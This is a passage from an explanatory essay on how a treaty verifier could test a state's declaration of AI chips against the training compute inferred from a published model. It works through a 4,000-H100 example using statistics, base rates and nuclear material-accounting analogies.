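This is the ordinary chip formula. Assuming high utilization favours the state when a verifier compares a stock with a model, but it counts against the state in compute accounting, because the declared work then accounts for fewer chip-hours. An honest state that achieved 40% utilization would have a fifth of its chip-hours unexplained if the verifier assumed 50%, and half if the verifier assumed 80%. Baker and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest using a utilization that developers can reach in practice, and even helping honest developers to reach it. Sensors could provide a further check. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power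 meter can reveal training hidden among other declared work.

The EU's AI Act already lets regulators request documents and information from developers, which is enough to compare two compute estimates, as Erben and colleagues propose. Records from cloud companies would add an upper limit on the size of a run, because they show the chips available to a customer but not necessarily how the customer used them. A developer could also split the work among several cloud companies. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so a European regulator would often need another government's help.

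All these methods work best on chips that the verifier already knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals and found that these focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones. Analysts can usually recognise a data centre of 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s) or more in satellite images by its cooling equipment, but smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Company records and other sources are more complete, but Koopmanschap and Barten still estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have no known owner.

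A finished model's training compute includes the work of every chip that trained it, declared or not, which makes the model one of the few sources of evidence about chips that no inspector has seen. Because this evidence is indirect, the verifier needs a rule for how far the training compute must exceed what the declared chips could have supplied before treating the gap as a sign of undeclared chips.

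### A declaration of 4,000 H100s

Suppose a state declares that it has 4,000 H100s and that one developer used all of them for 90 days to train a model. At 40% of their BF16 peak, the chips would have performed

4,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The developer publishes the weights, which show 200 billion active parameters, but not the number of training tokens. The verifier looks at similar models and assumes 25 trillion. The 6ND rule then gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.4 times what the declared chips would have delivered.

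If we take the estimate at face value, the model needed about 9,750 H100s, which is 5,750 more than the declaration lists. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a hidden site with 5,750 H100s would draw a little under 6 megawatts, and satellite images might well not show it.

The gap could also come from errors in the estimate. Suppose the 90% range is a factor of 2 either way for the model's training compute and a factor of 1.8 for utilization. By the rule used for Kimi K3, these combine to a factor K of about 2.5. The verifier can now measure the gap in standard deviations:

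z = ln(inferred FLOP ÷ FLOP from the declared chips) ÷ σ, where σ = ln K ÷ 1.645

Here σ is 0.56 and the logarithm of 2.4 is 0.89, so z is 1.6. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 5.5% of honest declarations would show a gap at least this large. That is close to the 5% threshold that researchers often use for statistical significance.

A threshold at this level produces false alarms when a verifier applies it to many models. If 20 declarations are honest and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one shows such a gap is about two in three. A verifier who publicised only the most suspicious of the 20 would be reporting a gap that chance alone usually produces.

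### Implausible and impossible gaps

A gap of 2.4 is implausible under ordinary assumptions, but it would be impossible only if no level of engineering skill could explain it. The table shows how much computing the 4,000 chips could do in 90 days under increasingly generous assumptions. The benchmark rows allow for 10% lost time.

| Assumption | Share of the BF16 peak | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
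| The verifier's estimate | 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Best benchmark speed in BF16 | 49% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Best benchmark speed in FP8 | 77% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Full BF16 peak throughout | 100% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Full FP8 peak throughout | 200% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |

The estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ is just below what the chips could do at their full BF16 peak and about half of what they could do in FP8. The model therefore doesn't contradict the declaration.

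No real BF16 run could supply the required compute, because it would need 98% of the peak, and the H100's practical limit is about 80%. In FP8, the developer would need 49% of the 8-bit peak for the whole run. The best benchmark reached 43%, and it lost no time to failures. Sustaining 49% would be remarkable, but a verifier couldn't call it impossible.

The training compute is also an estimate. If the developer used 12.5 trillion tokens instead of 25 trillion, the model took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the declared chips could have supplied that even in BF16. A verifier can show a contradiction only if the lowest defensible figure for the model exceeds the highest for the chips. If the compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, its lower end passes the FP8 peak only when the central figure exceeds 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times what the declared chips would normally deliver. It happens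 to match the tenfold difference that Erben and colleagues treat as evidence of non-compliance.

A reliable token count would make a contradiction much easier to establish. Training this model on more than about 51 trillion tokens would take more compute than the declared chips could supply in the declared number of days, even at their peak FP8 rate. The declaration would then have to be false or incomplete, though the problem might be the number of days rather than the number of chips.

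### From a gap to a probability

The 5.5% is the chance of seeing such a gap if the declaration is honest. It does not mean that the state is 94.5% likely to be cheating. To calculate that probability, the verifier also needs to know how common false declarations are (the base rate) and how often they produce such a gap.

Suppose 10 out of 200 declarations are false because the state has hidden chips, and the other 190 are honest. If half of the false ones and 5% of the honest ones show a gap of 2.4 or more, the verifier will see about 5 gaps from cheating states and 9.5 from honest ones. The probability that a state with such a gap has hidden chips is 5 ÷ 14.5, or about 34%.

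The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after seeing the gap = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the state has hidden chips than if it has none. In this example it is ten, because 50% is ten times 5%. The odds of hidden chips are 1 to 19 before the evidence and 10 to 19 after it, which is again a probability of 34%.

A ratio of about ten is reasonable for all gaps of 2.4 or more taken together. If a state really used 2.4 times as many chips as it declared, errors in either direction are equally likely, and half of such cases would show at least that gap. But this group includes gaps of five or ten, which are much stronger evidence. For a gap of exactly 2.4, the verifier should compare the heights of the two probability curves at that point, as Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* does for losses of nuclear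 material. If the curves are normal and equally wide, the ratio can't be higher than

e^(z² ÷ 2) = e^(1.6² ÷ 2) ≈ 3.6

With a base rate of 1 in 20, that raises the probability of hidden chips only to 16%. Even this assumes the state used its hidden chips to train the model. If half of all cheating states used them for something else and so left no unusual gap, the ratio falls to about 2.3 and the probability to 11%.

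The next table shows how the result depends on the base rate. The last column is for a gap of three standard deviations, where the ratio can reach 90.

| False declarations | Ratio of 3.6 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 9% | 48% |
| 1 in 20 | 16% | 34% | 83% |
| 1 in 5 | 47% | 71% | 96% |

Nobody knows the base rate for chip declarations, because no state has made one under a treaty. Nuclear records suggest that most discrepancies are innocent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it receives about three reports of lost material a year. Staff usually trace the discrepancy within a week to a measurement error, a bookkeeping mistake or an item left off the list. Only about one report a year needs a more detailed evaluation.

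Those reports come from licensed operators with little reason to cheat, and states can behave differently. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found few known attempts at serious violations of nuclear treaties. But early inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, so the known cases probably understate the true number. The base rate for cheating on chip declarations would also depend on the state. A state that cannot buy advanced chips legally and has an active smuggling trade has more to hide than one that can order them from Nvidia.

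### Five other explanations

The remaining probability, 84% in the example, is that something other than hidden chips explains the gap. The table lists five such explanations, what would have to be true for each to account for the whole gap at the original 40% utilization (except for the change of format), and the record that would show whether it is correct.

| Explanation | What would close the gap | Record that would settle it |
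|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | 12.4 million H100-hours abroad | Rental contract and payments, matched with the host data centre's logs |
| A longer run | 219 days instead of 90 | Dated checkpoints and the site's electricity records |
| A lower-bit format | FP8 at 49% of its peak | Training configuration and speed logs |
| Inherited weights | Another model that had already seen 15 trillion tokens | The first checkpoint, compared with the weights of earlier models |
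| An overestimated token count | 10 trillion tokens instead of 25 trillion | The training data log, checked by partial re-running |

The 6ND rule counts every token a model was trained on, wherever the training happened. If the developer started with somebody else's open model, the state's chips did only the later part of that training. Shavit would require developers to generate every model's starting weights from a short seed, so that they couldn't pass off the second half of a banned run as a new run. This would also reveal inherited weights. Without that rule, a verifier could try to recover the seed, as Unemployment Labs did for Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, and check whether an earlier model shares it.

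The explanations can also combine, so none of them has to be extreme. Switching to FP8 might make training about 1.6 times as fast, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B, which would reduce the gap from 2.4 to 1.5. If the developer also used 20 trillion tokens and trained for 110 days, the gap would disappear. A verifier who rejected each explanation because it couldn't close the whole gap alone would reach the wrong conclusion.

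Some of these explanations would still mean that the declaration was inaccurate. A state that said 90 days when the run took 219 made a false statement, even if it listed every chip. The treaty's rules for rented chips determine whether a foreign rental belonged in the declaration. If the state spread the 4,000 chips over several sites, it should have declared all of them, and the time lost to communication between sites would make the gap slightly larger.

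A more detailed declaration gives inspectors more chances to detect a false explanation. Baker cites Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite and told inspectors it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms, while the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. A developer that cites FP8 training to explain a gap between its declared chips and the compute its model needed would likewise have to produce configuration files, speed logs and checkpoints that agree with one another.

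### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have a standard way to judge whether a difference is larger than their measurement errors would explain. They calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF, which a glossary from the US Department of Energy defines as

MUF = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

The part in brackets is the amount of material that should be there according to the records, and the last term is the amount inspectors find. For countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. For powders and liquids, some difference is normal because every measurement has an error.

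Chips can fall under either rule, depending on how the verifier checks them. An inspector who compares serial numbers in a data centre with a register is counting items, so even one missing chip needs an explanation. A verifier who infers the number of chips from a model's training compute is estimating a quantity, as when weighing powder, but with a much larger measurement error.

The estimate in the chip example is far less precise than the accounting US rules expect of certain nuclear plants. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires these plants to investigate and report an inventory difference only if it is more than three times its standard error and above a fixed amount, such as 200 grams of plutonium. The fixed amount keeps tiny differences from triggering reports. A plant must also report if the standard error exceeds 0.125% of its active inventory. In the chip example, one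 standard deviation is a factor of 1.75.

With errors that large, a threshold of three standard deviations corresponds to a 5.3-fold gap. Only about one honest declaration in 700 would exceed it, but a state that used 2.4 times its declared chips would be flagged only 8% of the time. A state that declared 4,000 chips would have to use about 21,000 to face a 50% chance of detection.

Better measurements would reduce both kinds of error. If the verifier confirmed the figure of 25 trillion tokens, almost all the remaining uncertainty would come from utilization. The error factor would drop from 2.5 to 1.8, and the same gap would equal 2.5 standard deviations. If speed logs narrowed the factor to 1.5, the gap would equal 3.6 standard deviations, which is above the nuclear threshold. But the logs might instead show that the chips ran faster than the verifier had assumed, which would close the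 gap.

### When to ask and when to accuse

A low threshold catches more violations and accuses more honest states, so the right level depends on what the verifier plans to do. In terms of costs, the verifier should act when the probability of hidden chips is above

cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of missing a violation)

Asking for records does little harm. If a needless request does a twentieth as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold for making a request is about 5%, and the example's 16% is well above it. A formal finding that a state has broken a treaty can lead to sanctions or the end of the agreement. If a false finding does nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold for making a finding is 90%. With a base rate of 1 in 20, reaching 90% requires a likelihood ratio of at least 171, which takes a gap of about six when the error factor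 is 2.5.

These weightings of false accusations against missed violations are political judgements, and other people would choose different ones. Somebody who thinks a secret training run could cause a catastrophe would accept more false accusations. But a verifier that accused honest states too often would struggle to persuade anyone when it found a real violation.

Under the current US Code of Federal Regulations, nuclear operators set an "alarm threshold" based on the size of loss they want to detect, the probability of detecting it and the standard deviation of the test. Crossing the threshold triggers a response but does not establish theft. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for ambiguous evidence about AI chips. The verifier would first request clarification, then investigate the particular company or site, and then ask for more intrusive access than the treaty normally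 allows. In extreme cases, it could demand a temporary shutdown of some clusters, and the other states could impose partial penalties.

Suppose nine out of ten honest states could answer the first request with convincing records, while three out of ten cheating states could forge them. Good records would lower the probability of hidden chips in the example from 16% to about 6%, and a failure to produce any would raise it to 57%. That is high enough to justify an inspection but not a finding of cheating, because honest states sometimes lose records and companies may refuse to disclose contracts for commercial reasons.

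A state could also keep every gap just below the level that triggers a formal investigation, so the verifier should record gaps across several models. Three separate gaps of 2.4 could have a combined likelihood ratio of up to 46 if their errors were independent. If one bad assumption about token counts caused all three, the second and third would add almost no evidence.

To justify a finding, the verifier would usually need a different kind of evidence, such as chips at an undeclared site, purchase records for chips missing from the register, or a logged run that the declared chips could not have completed in the time. Baker notes that some nuclear agreements allow "challenge inspections" at almost any location in a country, which resolve ambiguities left by satellite images and intelligence reports. In the example, inspectors would need to find a site that could hold 5,750 H100s. They could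 not locate it from a gap in the arithmetic, but the gap could give them grounds to demand entry to a building they already suspected.
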